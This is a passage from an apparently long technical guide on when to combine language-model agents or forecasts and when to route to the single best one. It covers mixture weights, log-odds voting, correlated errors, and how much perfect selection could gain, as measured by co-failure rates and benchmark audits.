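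The idea goes back to Bates and Granger (1969), in *The Combination of Forecasts*, who combined two sets of forecasts of airline passenger traffic. They chose the weights that minimize the variance of the combined error. If the two forecasts have error standard deviations σ₁ and σ₂ and the correlation is ρ, the best weight on forecast 1 is

(σ₂² − ρσ₁σ₂) / (σ₁² + σ₂² − 2ρσ₁σ₂).

Radchenko, Vasnev and Wang (2023) show in *Too similar to combine?* how this weight changes as ρ rises. It reaches 1 when ρ = σ₁/σ₂, the threshold in the correlation test. *Early Warning with Calibrated and Sharper Probabilistic Forecasts* (2011) derives the same threshold from the condition that the best weight lies strictly between zero and one. The formula also works for beliefs, with risks in place of variances and cⱼₖ in place of ρσ₁σ₂. For agents 1 and 2 in the 80% case, the weight on agent 1 is (0.40 − 0.28)/(0.34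 + 0.40 − 0.56), or two thirds.

Liu and Vasnev (2026), in *Corrected Forecast Combinations*, reprint the monthly errors for 1953 behind Bates and Granger's example. The mean squared error was 196 for exponential smoothing, 188 for the Box-Jenkins method, and 150 for their equal-weight average. The correlation between the two sets of errors, calculated from the monthly figures without subtracting their averages, was 0.56. The Box-Jenkins forecast would have deserved all the weight only if the correlation had been at least about 0.98. Twelve months of data leave the exact correlation uncertain, but it was far below that threshold. The best weights for that year were roughly 53% on Box-Jenkins and 47% on exponential smoothing, which would have reduced the mean squared error of the equal-weight average by only about 0.1.

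Bates and Granger considered only pairs of forecasts. Newbold and Granger extended the method to larger groups in 1974, according to the review *Forecast combinations* (2022). Under this extension, hard routing to agent k requires that its risk be no larger than the expected product of its errors with those of every other agent. In the 80% case, agent 1 fails this condition because its risk is 0.34, while the products with agents 2 and 3 are 0.28 and 0.22. In the 95% case, it passes because its risk is 0.10 and the products are 0.13 and 0.16.

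### Combinations that are not averages

An agent that passes the test beats every weighted average with non-negative weights, but other ways of combining the same agents may beat it. For example, when A is right 95% of the time, agents 1 and 2 both give A too little probability. Multiplying their beliefs, as in log-linear pooling, gives 0.54 for A and 0.04 for the alternative, or 93% and 7% after rescaling. This pooled belief has a risk of 0.096, slightly below agent 1's 0.10.

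Negative weights would do even better here. If ρ exceeds σ₁/σ₂, Bates and Granger's formula gives forecast 1 a weight above 1 and forecast 2 a negative weight. Radchenko and colleagues explain that this helps when both forecasts miss on the same side, because the combination can lie outside the range between them. Weights of 7/6 on agent 1 and −1/6 on agent 2 produce a belief of exactly 0.95. But Radchenko and colleagues find that negative weights are unstable, because a small error in the estimated correlation can change them a lot.

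Krüger gives a general reason why an average may need sharpening. If each forecaster's average loss matches what its own stated uncertainty implies, a fixed average of their forecasts is underconfident. Its loss is lower than its stated uncertainty implies, by twice its expected diversity.

Information from outside the forecasts can help too. In the airline example, Liu and Vasnev added half of the previous month's error to each month's combined forecast. This cut the mean squared error from 150 to 103, well below what any fixed weights on the two forecasts could have achieved that year. The correction relies on errors persisting from month to month, so it has no obvious counterpart for unrelated questions.

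### The condition under logarithmic loss

Log loss needs a different test. Its measure of the distance between two beliefs depends on which belief comes first, and Krüger notes that it falls outside the family of scores described above. Let qⱼ be the probability that agent j puts on the correct answer. The mixture's log loss is −log Σ aⱼqⱼ, which is again convex in the weights. Moving a small weight ε from agent k to agent j changes the expected loss by approximately

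ε(1 − expected value of qⱼ/qₖ).

So agent k should get all the weight if and only if the expected value of qⱼ/qₖ, the ratio of the probabilities that agents j and k put on the correct answer, is at most 1 for every other agent j. To calculate this, the designer has to know the correct answers but needs only one probability per agent for each question.

When A is right 80% of the time, the expected ratio of agent 2's probability to agent 1's is

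0.8 × (0.6/0.9) + 0.2 × (0.4/0.1) = 0.53 + 0.80 = 1.33.

For agent 3 the ratio is 1.67, so agent 1 fails against both. When A is right 95% of the time, the ratios are 0.83 and 0.67, and agent 1 passes. Both ratios equal 1 when A is right 90% of the time, so the threshold is the same as under Brier loss. *Every pooling rule has its world* (2026) explains why the thresholds match. The best belief to report under any strictly proper score is the true probability, and with two options, an agent at the end of the range of beliefs is the best available exactly when the true probability lies at or beyond that agent's belief.

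Mixing can still lower one loss much more than the other. Suppose one agent puts 0.999 on its favoured option and is right 99.5% of the time, while another always puts 0.5 on each option. The best mixture gives the second agent 0.8% of the weight. The mixture's Brier loss is only 0.3% lower than the confident agent's, but its log loss is 11% lower, because log loss rises steeply as the probability given to the actual outcome approaches zero.

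With three options, whether the best agent should get all the weight can even depend on whether the loss is Brier or log. Suppose the true chances are 0.70, 0.24 and 0.06, agent k's belief is 0.70, 0.28 and 0.02, and agent j's is 0.62, 0.33 and 0.05. Under Brier loss, agent k should get all the weight, since the risk gap of 0.0114 exceeds the squared distance of 0.0098 between the two beliefs. Under log loss, agent j should get some weight, since the expected ratio of agent j's probability to agent k's is 1.05, which is above 1. Agent k gives the rare option only a third of its true probability, and agent j comes much closer.

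*Model Averaging and its Use in Economics* (2017) reports Geweke and Amisano's finding that, under logarithmic scoring, adding clearly inferior models to a mixture could substantially improve its predictions. A designer who drops agents because of poor individual scores may therefore discard useful ones.

### When one expert is enough and when a pair is better

He, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Statistical Understanding of Mixture-of-Experts*, analyse both situations for mixture-of-experts layers. Their experts output numbers, and they measure squared distance from a target function, the average correct output for each input. They divide the inputs into regions, each with a linear score (a weighted sum of the input's features plus a constant) that is higher there than any other region's score. A top-1 (hard) router can then pick an expert for each region by comparing scores.

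Top-1 routing can do well if every region has a dominant expert, meaning one that is close to the target throughout the region. In that case, He and colleagues show that its expected error is at most a constant times the sum of two parts: the dominant experts' errors in their own regions, and the error added by learning the experts and the router. The proof assumes that there are at least as many experts as regions, that outputs and router parameters are bounded, and that inputs do not cluster along the regions' boundaries. It also assumes that the regions' scores have clearly different slopes and that the noise is well behaved. The learning procedure combines a grid of candidate routers, and He and colleagues present it as a theoretical benchmark, not as a replacement for ordinary training.

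This is an upper bound with an unspecified constant, so it does not prove that top-1 routing beats mixing. A dominant expert could even fail the Brier test, but a mixture would then improve on it only slightly. If the expert's squared error is 0.01, a mixture can reduce it by at most 0.01.

The advantage of routing over a fixed mixture can be much larger. Suppose each of two experts contributes 0.04 to the overall squared error on its own half of the inputs, and 1 on the other half. The result from He and colleagues implies that every fixed mixture of the two has an error of at least 0.16. Sending each input to the right expert gives an error of 0.08.

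Many networks set their weights with softmax, which makes each expert's weight proportional to the exponential of its score. Every expert then gets some weight, so softmax can only approximate hard routing. Take two regions that meet at zero, and let the difference between the two scores be 20 times the distance from the boundary. At a distance of 0.2, the correct expert gets 98% of the weight, but at 0.01 it gets only 55%. Steeper scores would narrow this blurred strip, but He and colleagues let the size of the router's parameters grow only with the logarithm of the number of experts. Given that limit, they show that the smoothing error is at most of order

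number of regions / log(number of experts).

For a fixed number of regions, going from 8 experts to 64 halves this bound. The result also assumes that the inputs' margins from the boundaries have bounded density and that the permitted parameters include sufficiently steep scores. In a simple case of two regions and evenly spread inputs, He and colleagues find that the squared error in the weights is actually of order 1/log(number of experts), with nearly all of it coming from inputs near the boundary.

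An error in the weights doesn't always cause an equally large error in the output. Suppose the boundary lies where the two experts are equally accurate. If their outputs are the same, it doesn't matter how the router divides the weight. If they differ, one is too high and the other is too low by the same amount, so their average is right. Smoothing adds a lot of error when one expert is much more accurate than the other right up to the boundary, and the general bound allows for that.

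He and colleagues then consider regions where a pair of experts is better than one. They assume that in each region, the best fixed mixture of two experts has a lower squared error than a perfect selector that picks the best single expert separately for every input. The advantage in region r is at least some positive amount δᵣ, and different regions use different pairs. Under these assumptions,

error of the best top-1 router ≥ error of the best pairs + Σ δᵣ.

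For example, if the target is 10 and the only two experts output 11 and 9, every hard router has a squared error of 1, while the equal mixture has none. More training data for the router cannot remove this minimum error. A learned top-1 system also has an error near or above this minimum if its experts are close enough to the ones in the assumption. Softmax routers, and sparse routers that use at least two experts, avoid this minimum because they can represent the mixtures. Softmax routers still have the smoothing error, and their guarantee requires that neither expert in a pair has an ideal weight close to zero.

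He and colleagues assume more than a failed Brier test shows. Suppose two kinds of input are equally common within a region, and one expert has errors of 0 and 2 on them while the other has errors of 2 and 0. Each expert has a mean squared error of 2. Their average has an error of 1 on both kinds, so its mean squared error is 1, and mixing beats either expert alone on the test. But a router that could tell the two kinds of input apart would have no error. When the best agent fails the test on a group of questions, a designer can therefore either mix agents or look for a finer way to route, although under He and colleagues' assumption only mixing can remove the extra error.

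## Adjust the test when the output is a vote or a single answer

Brier loss scores probabilities, but users often see only an answer, which is either right or wrong. Scoring the same agents by how often they are right can change which arrangement is best. In the astronomy example, the three agents put 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3 on option A, and A is right 80% of the time. A system can turn a belief into an answer by returning the most probable option, or by sampling, which means drawing an option at random with the stated probabilities. Language models often sample when they write text. For agent 1 and two mixtures, the results are:

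| | Brier risk | Accuracy, most probable option | Accuracy, sampled option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 alone | 0.34 | 80% | 74% |
| Two thirds agent 1, one third agent 2 | 0.32 | 80% | 68% |
| Equal mixture of all three | 0.40 | 80% | 56% |

The mixture of agents 1 and 2 has the lowest Brier risk. This mixture loses its advantage if the system returns the most probable option, because agent 1 and both mixtures always answer A. If the system samples its answer instead, agent 1 is six points more accurate than this mixture.

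When answers are scored as right or wrong, a combination can differ in accuracy from the best agent only on questions where the two give different answers. The combination beats the best agent if it gets more of those questions right.

### Disagreement can help a vote or hurt it

Brown and Kuncheva (2010), in *“Good” and “Bad” Diversity in Majority Vote Ensembles*, argue that the right measure of diversity depends on how a system scores answers and how it combines them. For majority votes on two-option questions, they derive

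majority's error rate = agents' average error rate − good diversity + bad diversity.

To see where the two terms come from, take one question and let d be the share of agents that vote against the majority. If the majority is right, the dissenters are wrong, so the agents' average error is d and the majority's error is 0. Disagreement reduces the error by d, which is good diversity. If the majority is wrong, the dissenters are right, so the average error is 1 − d and the majority's error is 1. Disagreement adds d to the error, which is bad diversity. Averaging over all questions gives the formula.

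A mixture is never worse than its agents' average under Brier loss, but a majority vote can have a much higher error rate than its agents do on average. Brown and Kuncheva consider three agents that are each right 60% of the time. In the best case, exactly two agents are right on 90% of questions and none is right on the other 10%, so the majority is right 90% of the time. In the worst case, all three are right on 40% of questions and only one is right on the other 60%, so the majority is right 40% of the time. If the agents' errors were independent, the majority would be right 64.8% of the time. A majority vote of T agents can have an error rate up to 2T/(T + 1) times their average, which is 1.5 times for three agents and approaches double for large groups.

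Unlabeled questions are therefore less useful here than under Brier loss. A designer can use them to measure how often agents disagree, but needs the correct answers to know how much of the disagreement is good.

Small groups also vary a lot in performance. Brown and Kuncheva drew voters from a pool of 2,000 simple classifiers that were only slightly better than chance. Some groups of three did very well and others very badly, while groups of 1,001 performed about the same.

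### Weighting votes by log-odds

A majority vote counts a weak agent as much as a strong one. There is a better rule if the designer knows each agent's accuracy, the agents err independently, and each question has two options that are equally likely to be right before the agents vote.

An agent that is right with probability p has odds of p/(1 − p) of being right, so an accuracy of 90% means odds of 9. When independent agents vote, the odds in favour of an option are the product of its supporters' odds divided by the product of its opponents' odds. Taking logarithms turns the products into sums, so the best rule gives each vote a weight of

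log(p/(1 − p))

and chooses the option with the larger total. This weight is the agent's log-odds. An agent at 50% gets no weight, and an agent below 50% gets a negative weight, so its vote counts against the option it chose. Nitzan and Paroush published the rule in *Optimal Decision Rules in Uncertain Dichotomous Choice Situations* (1982).

*Optimizing group judgmental accuracy in the presence of interdependencies* (Shapley and Grofman, 1984) gives an example of five voters whose accuracies are 0.9, 0.9, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.6. One of the best voters alone is right 90% of the time, while a simple majority of the five is right 87.7% of the time. With log-odds weights, the two best voters decide when they agree, and a majority of the other three decides when they don't. This rule is right 92.7% of the time.

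An agent's log-odds weight depends only on its own accuracy, but its influence also depends on the rest of the group. In another of Shapley and Grofman's examples, three voters have accuracies of 0.55, 0.60 and 0.70, and the best rule is to always follow the third. Raising the first voter's accuracy to 0.65 makes a simple majority the best rule, with an accuracy of 0.719.

### When the best agent should decide alone

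In *Between the expert and majority rules*, Berend and Sapir call always following the group's most accurate member the expert rule, and counting every vote equally the majority rule. If all the agents are at least 50% accurate, the expert rule is optimal exactly when the best agent's log-odds are at least the sum of the others'. Equivalently, the best agent's odds must be at least the product of the others', which is easier to check. Otherwise, the others can outweigh the best agent when they all oppose it.

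Suppose agent 1 has an accuracy of 0.9, or odds of 9, and two equally accurate partners. The majority answer differs from agent 1's only when both partners disagree with agent 1.

| Partners' accuracy | Product of partners' odds | Partners overrule a right answer | Partners correct a wrong answer | Majority accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 5.4 | 8.1% | 4.9% | 0.868 |
| 0.75 | 9 | 5.6% | 5.6% | 0.900 |
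| 0.80 | 16 | 3.6% | 6.4% | 0.928 |

With partners at 0.70, agent 1 should decide alone. At 0.75 the two rules tie, and at 0.80 the majority is better.

It takes more agents to overrule agent 1 when each is weaker. An agent with an accuracy of 0.6 has odds of 1.5, and five of them together have odds of 7.6, so agent 1 should prevail even when all five oppose it. A sixth raises the product to 11.4, enough to overrule agent 1 if all six agree. Giving every agent in such a group an equal vote can make the group much less accurate than its best member. *Thirteen Theorems in Search of the Truth* (Grofman, Owen and Feld, 1983) gives an extreme example in which one voter is always right, two others are each right 28% of the time, and the majority is right only 48% of the time.

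To see how often each rule is best, Nitzan and Paroush simulated groups whose members' accuracies were drawn at random between 50% and 100%. According to Berend and Sapir, the expert rule was optimal for 67.5% of groups of three, and the majority rule for the rest. In groups of five, the expert rule was optimal 19.9% of the time and the majority rule 2.2%. Most did best with a rule in between, such as following the best member unless the next three all disagree. These figures probably overstate how often the expert rule would be best for a pool of language models, since a designer would usually choose models closer in accuracy than random draws from such a wide range.

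More options make the expert rule harder to justify. Ai, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Majority Voting*, extend the optimal vote to K options, with a weight of

log((K − 1)p/(1 − p)).

With four options, partners of the 0.9 agent need an accuracy of only about 0.634 to break even, compared with 0.75 with two options. The threshold is lower because two agents with independent errors rarely choose the same wrong option, so their agreement is stronger evidence. Ai and colleagues shuffle the option labels to spread each agent's errors evenly over the wrong labels. But two agents can still choose the same tempting option, such as Saturn in the planet question, and then their agreement is weaker evidence than the formula assumes.

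The choice of weights can determine whether a combination beats its best model. In *A Jury, Not an Electorate*, Rozza, Mambelli and colleagues (2026) combined nine small language models of very different accuracy. Their figures imply that a simple majority vote was about 12 points less accurate than the best model. Using each model's full distribution over answers instead of only its top answer added 8.4 points. Log-odds weights added another 5.5, which put the combination 2.0 points above the best model.

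### When the partners share their errors

The result in the 0.9 example depends on the agents being independent. Suppose the two partners at 0.80 are copies of one model and always give the same answer. They outvote agent 1 whenever they disagree with it, so the majority is right 80% of the time, not 92.8%. Log-odds weights don't help if the designer still treats the partners as independent, because that puts their combined odds at 16 instead of 4.

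Shapley and Grofman recommend grouping correlated voters into blocs, finding the best rule within each bloc, and treating each bloc as one voter. The two copies then form a single voter with odds of 4, so agent 1 should decide.

The partners don't have to be identical for this to matter. If their errors have a correlation of c with each other but none with agent 1's, the majority's accuracy is

0.928 − 0.128c.

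It falls below agent 1's 0.9 once c exceeds about 0.22.

Real models are well beyond that. Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu (2026), in *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model*, tested 12 language models on medical questions they had recast as true-or-false statements. In their statistical model, each language model has a hidden score on every question and makes an error when the score falls below a threshold. The hidden scores had an average correlation of 0.55, with correlations of around 0.7 to 0.8 within a family of models and around 0.4 to 0.5 across families.

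For two agents that are each right 80% of the time, a correlation of 0.55 between hidden scores corresponds to a correlation of about 0.33 between errors. If the hidden scores of every pair in the example had a correlation of 0.55, including the pairs with agent 1, the majority would be right about 87% of the time, less often than agent 1 alone. Even when both partners voted against it, agent 1 would be right about two times in three.

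Adding more agents doesn't solve the problem, because Condorcet's jury theorem assumes independent errors. Turkmen and colleagues show that with equally correlated agents of equal accuracy p, the error rate cannot fall below

Φ(Φ⁻¹(1 − p)/√ρ),

where ρ is the correlation between hidden scores and Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. With p = 0.8 and ρ = 0.55, the limit is 12.8%. One agent at 90% would therefore beat any number of agents at 80%.

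The medical results show how misleading it can be to assume that models err independently. In one run, the first three models that the selection method chose were right 83.1%, 82.2% and 77.4% of the time. If their errors had been independent, a majority vote would have been right 90.5% of the time. Turkmen and colleagues used five models and a more sophisticated rule than a majority vote, but their best result, averaged over several runs, was 83.7%, barely better than the best model alone.

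A group can also be more accurate when its members' errors are dependent than when they are independent. Shapley and Grofman describe three voters, one of whom is certain to be wrong on each question, though nobody knows which. The other two are each right 90% of the time. Each voter is right 60% of the time overall, but the majority is right 81% of the time. Following a two-to-one majority and rejecting a unanimous verdict, which must be wrong because one voter always is, raises this to 82%. No weighted vote can reproduce that rule.

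With enough labeled questions, a designer can look for such patterns by recording which answer is usually right for each combination of votes. Turkmen and colleagues combined their models this way. But the number of combinations doubles with each added agent, reaching 4,096 for 12 agents, and many were too rare to estimate well.

### Picking one agent at random

Some systems use weights as probabilities. They pick one agent at random, with each agent's chance equal to its weight, and return that agent's answer. If agent j has weight aⱼ and accuracy pⱼ, the system's expected accuracy is

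Σ aⱼpⱼ.

This is linear in the weights, with no diversity term. Equal weights on agents with accuracies of 0.9 and 0.7 give 0.8, and moving weight to the better agent raises that. If the designer knows which agent is best for a question, that agent should get all the weight, however different the others are. The same is true under any loss, for the same reason as with Jacobs and colleagues' separate loss.

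Sampling an answer from the equal-weight average of the agents' beliefs is equivalent to picking an agent at random and sampling from its belief. On the planet question, both methods answer Jupiter half the time, while sampling from agent 1 alone would be right 80% of the time.

Fu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) use this equivalence to save computation in *Rethinking LLM Ensembling from the Perspective of Mixture Models*. Averaging next-token probabilities normally means running every model for each token. They instead pick one model at random, with probability equal to its weight, and sample the token from it. Each token's probability is still the weighted sum of the models' probabilities for it, so the output has the same distribution. Their method was 1.78 to 2.68 times as fast as running the models one after another.

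When the answer is one token, such as the letter of an option, the linear argument applies in full, and averaging cannot beat the best model. With longer answers, the system picks a model again for each token. Suppose a correct answer takes two tokens. Model 1 has a 90% chance of getting the first token right and, if it does, a 50% chance of getting the second right. Model 2's chances are reversed. Either model alone is right 45% of the time, as is a system that picks one of them for the whole answer. A system that picks between them with equal odds at each token has a 70% chance of getting each one right, so it is right 49% of the time. A router that always picked the better model for each token would be right 81% of the time.

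Fu and colleagues found gains of this kind on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Two small Qwen models were right 79.8% and 79.4% of the time. Averaging their probabilities raised accuracy to 83.1%, and picking a model at random for each token raised it to 83.0%. On ARC, a test of general knowledge, the better Qwen model scored 81.8%, the other scored 46.2%, and both ways of combining them scored 81.1%. The gains may be somewhat overstated, because Fu and colleagues tried a range of weights and reported the best. They also sampled from every model, so the results don't show whether mixing would beat the better model if that model always chose its most probable token.

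### Why greedy decoding is different

Greedy decoding means always choosing the most probable token. The equivalence fails under greedy decoding because the most probable token in the average can differ from a randomly chosen agent's most probable token. With equal weights on the planet question, the average puts 0.5 on Jupiter and 0.4 on Saturn, so a greedy system always answers Jupiter. If the system instead picks an agent at random and returns that agent's most probable answer, it answers Jupiter only a third of the time, because agents 2 and 3 both rank Saturn first.

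The most probable option under the average can even be one that no agent ranks first. Suppose one agent puts 0.55 on Saturn and 0.45 on Jupiter, and another puts 0.55 on Mercury and 0.45 on Jupiter. Their average puts 0.45 on Jupiter and 0.275 on each of the others. Greedy decoding from the average returns Jupiter, which is correct, although either agent alone would have given a wrong answer.

Averaging can improve on the best agent under greedy decoding even when the answer is a single token, but it can also replace a right answer with a wrong one. As with a vote, the designer has to compare averaging with the best agent on the questions where their answers differ. The computational shortcut also doesn't work here, because greedy decoding still requires running every model for each token, as Fu and colleagues note.

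## Measure how much perfect selection could gain

When a system returns one agent's answer unchanged, a designer can grade every agent on the same set of questions to calculate the most that selection could gain. Josef Chen (2026), in *When Every Model Is Wrong at Once, No Ensemble Can Win*, recommends doing this before building a router, because even a perfect one may add too little to be worthwhile.

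### The ceiling on selection

If every agent gets a question wrong, a system that returns one of their answers gets it wrong too. This limits routers and cascades. It also limits votes, because the winning answer always comes from at least one agent. Write β for the co-failure rate, the share of questions that every agent gets wrong. Then

accuracy of any selection ≤ 1 − β.

Perfect selection returns a right answer whenever some agent has one, so it reaches this ceiling. If the best single agent has accuracy p*, then

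oracle gain = (1 − β) − p* = (best agent's error rate) − β.

Shihab, Al Ahsan and Swaqeeb (2026), in *Opportunity Is Not Realizability*, describe the oracle gain as the share of questions that the best agent gets wrong and at least one other agent gets right. For example, if the best agent misses 16 questions in 100, and all the other agents miss the same 5 of those 16, perfect selection would raise accuracy by 11 percentage points.

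Adding an agent, even a bad one, cannot lower the ceiling, so a large pool can have a high ceiling without making it any easier to choose the right agent for each question.

### How to make the check

1. Grade every agent on one set of questions, kept apart from any that will train the router.
2. Find the agent with the highest accuracy.
3. Count the questions that every agent missed, and read them to make sure the grading is right.
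4. Put confidence limits on the co-failure rate and on the best agent's accuracy.
5. Compare the largest gain that these limits allow with the cost of the system.

For the co-failure rate, Josef Chen uses the lower end of a 95% Clopper-Pearson interval, a standard interval for a rate estimated from a count. If the true rate were at that lower end, a count at least as high as the observed one would occur only 2.5% of the time. The best agent's accuracy needs a more cautious limit because the designer picked that agent for its score, and luck may have helped it come first. The designer can allow for this by dividing the permitted chance of error by the number of agents.

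Suppose a designer grades ten agents on 400 questions. The best agent is right on 90%, and all ten agents miss the same 20 questions, or 5%. Perfect selection would be right on the other 95%, so the measured oracle gain is 5 points. But the true co-failure rate could be as low as about 3%, which would raise the ceiling to 97%, and the best agent's true accuracy could be as low as 85%. The true gain could therefore be as large as 12 points.

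If a right answer is worth five cents more than a wrong one, a gain of 12 points is worth $6 per 1,000 questions. A router that costs more than that to run isn't worth building. This check can't show whether a cheaper one is worth building, because a real router may achieve only a small part of the oracle gain.

### Reading the questions that every agent missed

Josef Chen's own results show why the third step matters. Chen graded 67 models from 21 providers on 330 questions from MATH-500, a set of free-form mathematics problems, and first reported in June 2026 that all 67 models had missed 17 of the questions. An audit later found that all 17 were evaluation errors, 16 caused by grading defects and one by a truncated answer. Some reference answers, such as "864 inches²", were in a form that no response could match. Chen published corrected figures in September.

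| | June release | After the audit |
|---|---|---|
| Best single model | 83.6% | 98.8% |
| Perfect selection | 94.8% | 100% |
| Questions every model missed | 17 of 330 | 0 of 330 |
| Oracle gain | 11.2 points | 1.2 points |

The grading errors evidently affected many more than the 17 questions, since correcting them raised the best model's accuracy by 15 points. Presumably the grader had been rejecting right answers from strong models while accepting the same answers from models that wrote them differently. Each such case looks like a question that a router could get right by choosing a different model. After the correction, the oracle gain was only four questions.

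The confidence limits still allow a gain of up to 4.8 points, because with 330 questions and 67 candidates for best model, the lower limit on the best model's accuracy is 95.2%. At least one model answered each of the 330 questions correctly, but that is consistent with a true co-failure rate of up to about 1.1%.

The audit also overturned an apparent finding that removing the answer options exposes failures shared by every model. GPQA-Diamond is a set of graduate-level science questions with four options each. In the June release, the best of 52 models was right on 84.6% of 130 questions, and at least one model answered each question correctly, so the oracle gain was 15.4 points. Without the options, all the models in a smaller pool missed the same 10 of 79 questions (12.7%), but most of those ten could not be answered without the options. Among 54 questions that passed a screen for this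 problem, Josef Chen found none that every model missed. The result depends a little on the grading rule. Five judge models decided by majority whether an answer was right, and if all five had been required to accept it, four questions would have counted as missed by every model.

Across all the benchmarks in the audit, only one question still counted as a co-failure. It was one of 124 from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test, and raters considered it ambiguous. One co-failure is too few to estimate how often strong models all fail together.

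Medical questions show a similar pattern. In *From Small to Large* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 audited answer keys without seeing any model's answers. After review, the audit had flagged 65 of the 107 questions that all twelve models missed and none of 60 that all twelve solved. This contrast is hard to dismiss, although clinicians might disagree with some of the model's flags.

*How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) sorts apparent failures into three kinds that would suit such a review. In a model error, the question and reference answer are sound and the model is wrong. In a grader error, the grader rejects a correct answer. In a benchmark error, the question or reference answer is defective. Only model errors belong in the co-failure count.

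Some shared failures remain after this kind of check. *Execution-grounded evaluation reveals hidden failures in language-model calculations for environmental science* (2026) screened its hardest problems for faulty references. On a problem about effective gravity that passed the screening, 27 of 48 runs returned the same wrong value. A few runs got it right, so perfect selection would have succeeded where a majority vote failed.

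### Why pairwise correlations cannot replace the count

Developers often measure how correlated two agents' errors are. For a pool of two, that is enough to calculate the co-failure rate. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use the identity

P(both wrong) = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁))√(p₂(1 − p₂)),

where p₁ and p₂ are the error rates and ρ is the correlation between errors, counting each answer as simply right or wrong. If the error rates are 10% and 5%, both agents are wrong on 0.5% of questions when their errors are independent, and on 5% when the overlap is as large as possible.

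With three or more agents, the error rates and pairwise correlations no longer determine the co-failure rate. Suppose there are four equally common kinds of question, and compare two pools of three agents:

| Kind of question | Agents that are wrong in pool A | Agents that are wrong in pool B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | 1, 2 and 3 |
| 2 | 1 and 2 | 3 |
| 3 | 1 and 3 | 2 |
| 4 | 2 and 3 | 1 |

In both pools, each agent is wrong half the time and each pair is wrong together a quarter of the time, so every pairwise correlation is zero. Yet the co-failure rate is zero in pool A and 25% in pool B, so perfect selection gains 50 points in pool A and 25 in pool B.

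Other pairwise measures have the same limitation. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measures how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. It finds that such agreement is more common among accurate models and among models from the same developer. This measure helps predict when a vote will go wrong, but it doesn't show how often every model in the pool is wrong.

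The problem can get worse as the pool grows. Suppose 5% of questions defeat every agent, and on the rest each agent errs independently 20% of the time. With m agents, the co-failure rate is

0.05 + 0.95 × 0.2ᵐ,

which is 8.8% for two agents and 5.0% for ten. Turkmen and colleagues model shared errors with correlated hidden scores. A model of that kind, fitted to these agents' error rates and correlations, would match the 8.8% for two agents. But as the pool grew, its prediction would fall towards zero, because it has no way to represent questions that defeat everyone.

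In the June figures for MATH-500, the models all failed together more than twice as often as their pairwise correlations implied. The cause turned out to be faulty grading, so the figures aren't a real example of the mathematical point, which still holds. An unexpectedly high co-failure rate shows that something affects all the agents at once, and the designer has to read the questions to find out what.

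### Lucky answers inflate the oracle gain

The 15.4-point oracle gain on GPQA-Diamond probably includes some lucky guesses. Suppose 52 agents know nothing and choose at random among four options. The chance that they all miss a question is 0.75⁵², or about one in three million. Perfect selection would almost certainly score 100% on 130 questions, while the luckiest agent would score about a third. The apparent oracle gain would be around 66 points, yet no router could expect to get more than 25% of new questions right.

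At least one model in a pool of this size will therefore usually answer a multiple-choice question correctly, even if they are all guessing. The free-response version is better evidence that the models' knowledge differs, because guesses are rarely right without answer choices.

Language models can also get questions right by luck when their answers vary from run to run. A designer can correct for this by running every agent twice, choosing the best agent for each question from the first run, and scoring that agent on the second. Random guessers then score 25% again. *VidRouteBench* (2026) did this for video-generation systems, and 47% of the apparent gain remained.

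The share of the gain that comes from luck depends on the pool. In pools of open models, *How Much of the Routing Gap Is Real?* (Teng-Ruei Chen, 2026) attributes 12% to 36% of the gap between routers and perfect selection to the luck of a single draw. The share was much larger in *Oracle Gaps in Reliability Coverage* (Cakiroglu, Dalkilic and Kurban, 2026), which compared five versions of one vision-language model that differed only in their random training seeds. Chance alone reproduced 0.096 of an estimated gap of 0.113. That is unsurprising, since nothing in their training would have made the five versions specialize.

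Among models that differ more, luck can matter less. In *Most of the LLM Routing Gap Is Task Type*, Lee (2026) ran 14 recent models twice on 294 questions. The settings were identical and meant to remove randomness, but 5.4% of the scores changed between runs. On the first run, the best model missed 31 questions that another model got right. When Lee counted an answer as right only if it was right both times, there were still 29 such questions.

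Repeating a question doesn't reveal every lucky answer. A model that always picks option C when it doesn't know will be right on every run if C is correct. Shuffling the options between runs would expose this kind of guessing.

### How much of the gain routers capture

Shihab and colleagues measured both the oracle gain and what routers made of it, using eight open models with up to 7 billion parameters. Accuracies are percentages and gains are percentage points:

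| Test | Best model | Perfect selection | Oracle gain (95% interval) | Gain of the best router |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 87.3 | 97.0 | 9.7 (1.6 to 18.1) | 1.4 |
| HellaSwag | 65.7 | 93.7 | 28.0 (16.2 to 39.3) | 2.6 |
| GSM8K | 66.0 | 86.0 | 20.0 (4.1 to 35.6) | 1.5 |
| MMLU | 60.7 | 91.3 | 30.7 (18.1 to 42.6) | 2.3 |

The intervals account for picking the best model using the same questions, but not for guessing, which matters most on MMLU. If eight agents chose at random among four options, at least one would be right 90% of the time, almost as often as with these eight models. GSM8K requires a numerical answer, so guessing contributes much less to its 20-point gain.

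The best router captured only 7.5% to 14.4% of the oracle gain. Shihab and colleagues also compared 11 policies, of which three were routers and eight each always used one model. After accounting for having chosen the best of the 11, they could not confirm on any of the four tests that this policy beat the best single model.

Larger comparisons found similar results. *The Routing Plateau* (2026) tested 21 routing methods on five benchmarks, and all stayed far below perfect selection. Lee reports that the best trailed it by 10 to 30 points. Together, more training data, larger text encoders and fuller training added only 1.24 points on average. *LLMRouterBench* (2026), which covers 33 models and 21 datasets, reports that several recent routers, including commercial ones, did not reliably beat a simple baseline. *Embedding Geometry Shapes LLM Routing* (2026) tested routers on questions unlike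 their training data, and none beat the best single model in the main comparison.

Josef Chen's June release included a similar test of one learned router on questions from several subjects. The router captured about 9% of the oracle gain, with an interval that included zero. No router was tested on the pools of 67 and 52 models because the records did not include the text of the questions, which a router needs. It is therefore unknown how much of the 15.4 points on GPQA-Diamond a router could capture.

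Some of the gain may not require a trained router. Lee found that assigning one fixed model to each type of task, such as coding or mathematics, would recover 21 of the 29 improvable questions. With the assignments Lee adopted, which also took cost into account, the models answered 262 of the 294 questions correctly for $3.33. The best single model answered 245 correctly for $7.69. But Lee chose and scored the assignments on the same questions, so they would probably do somewhat worse on new ones.

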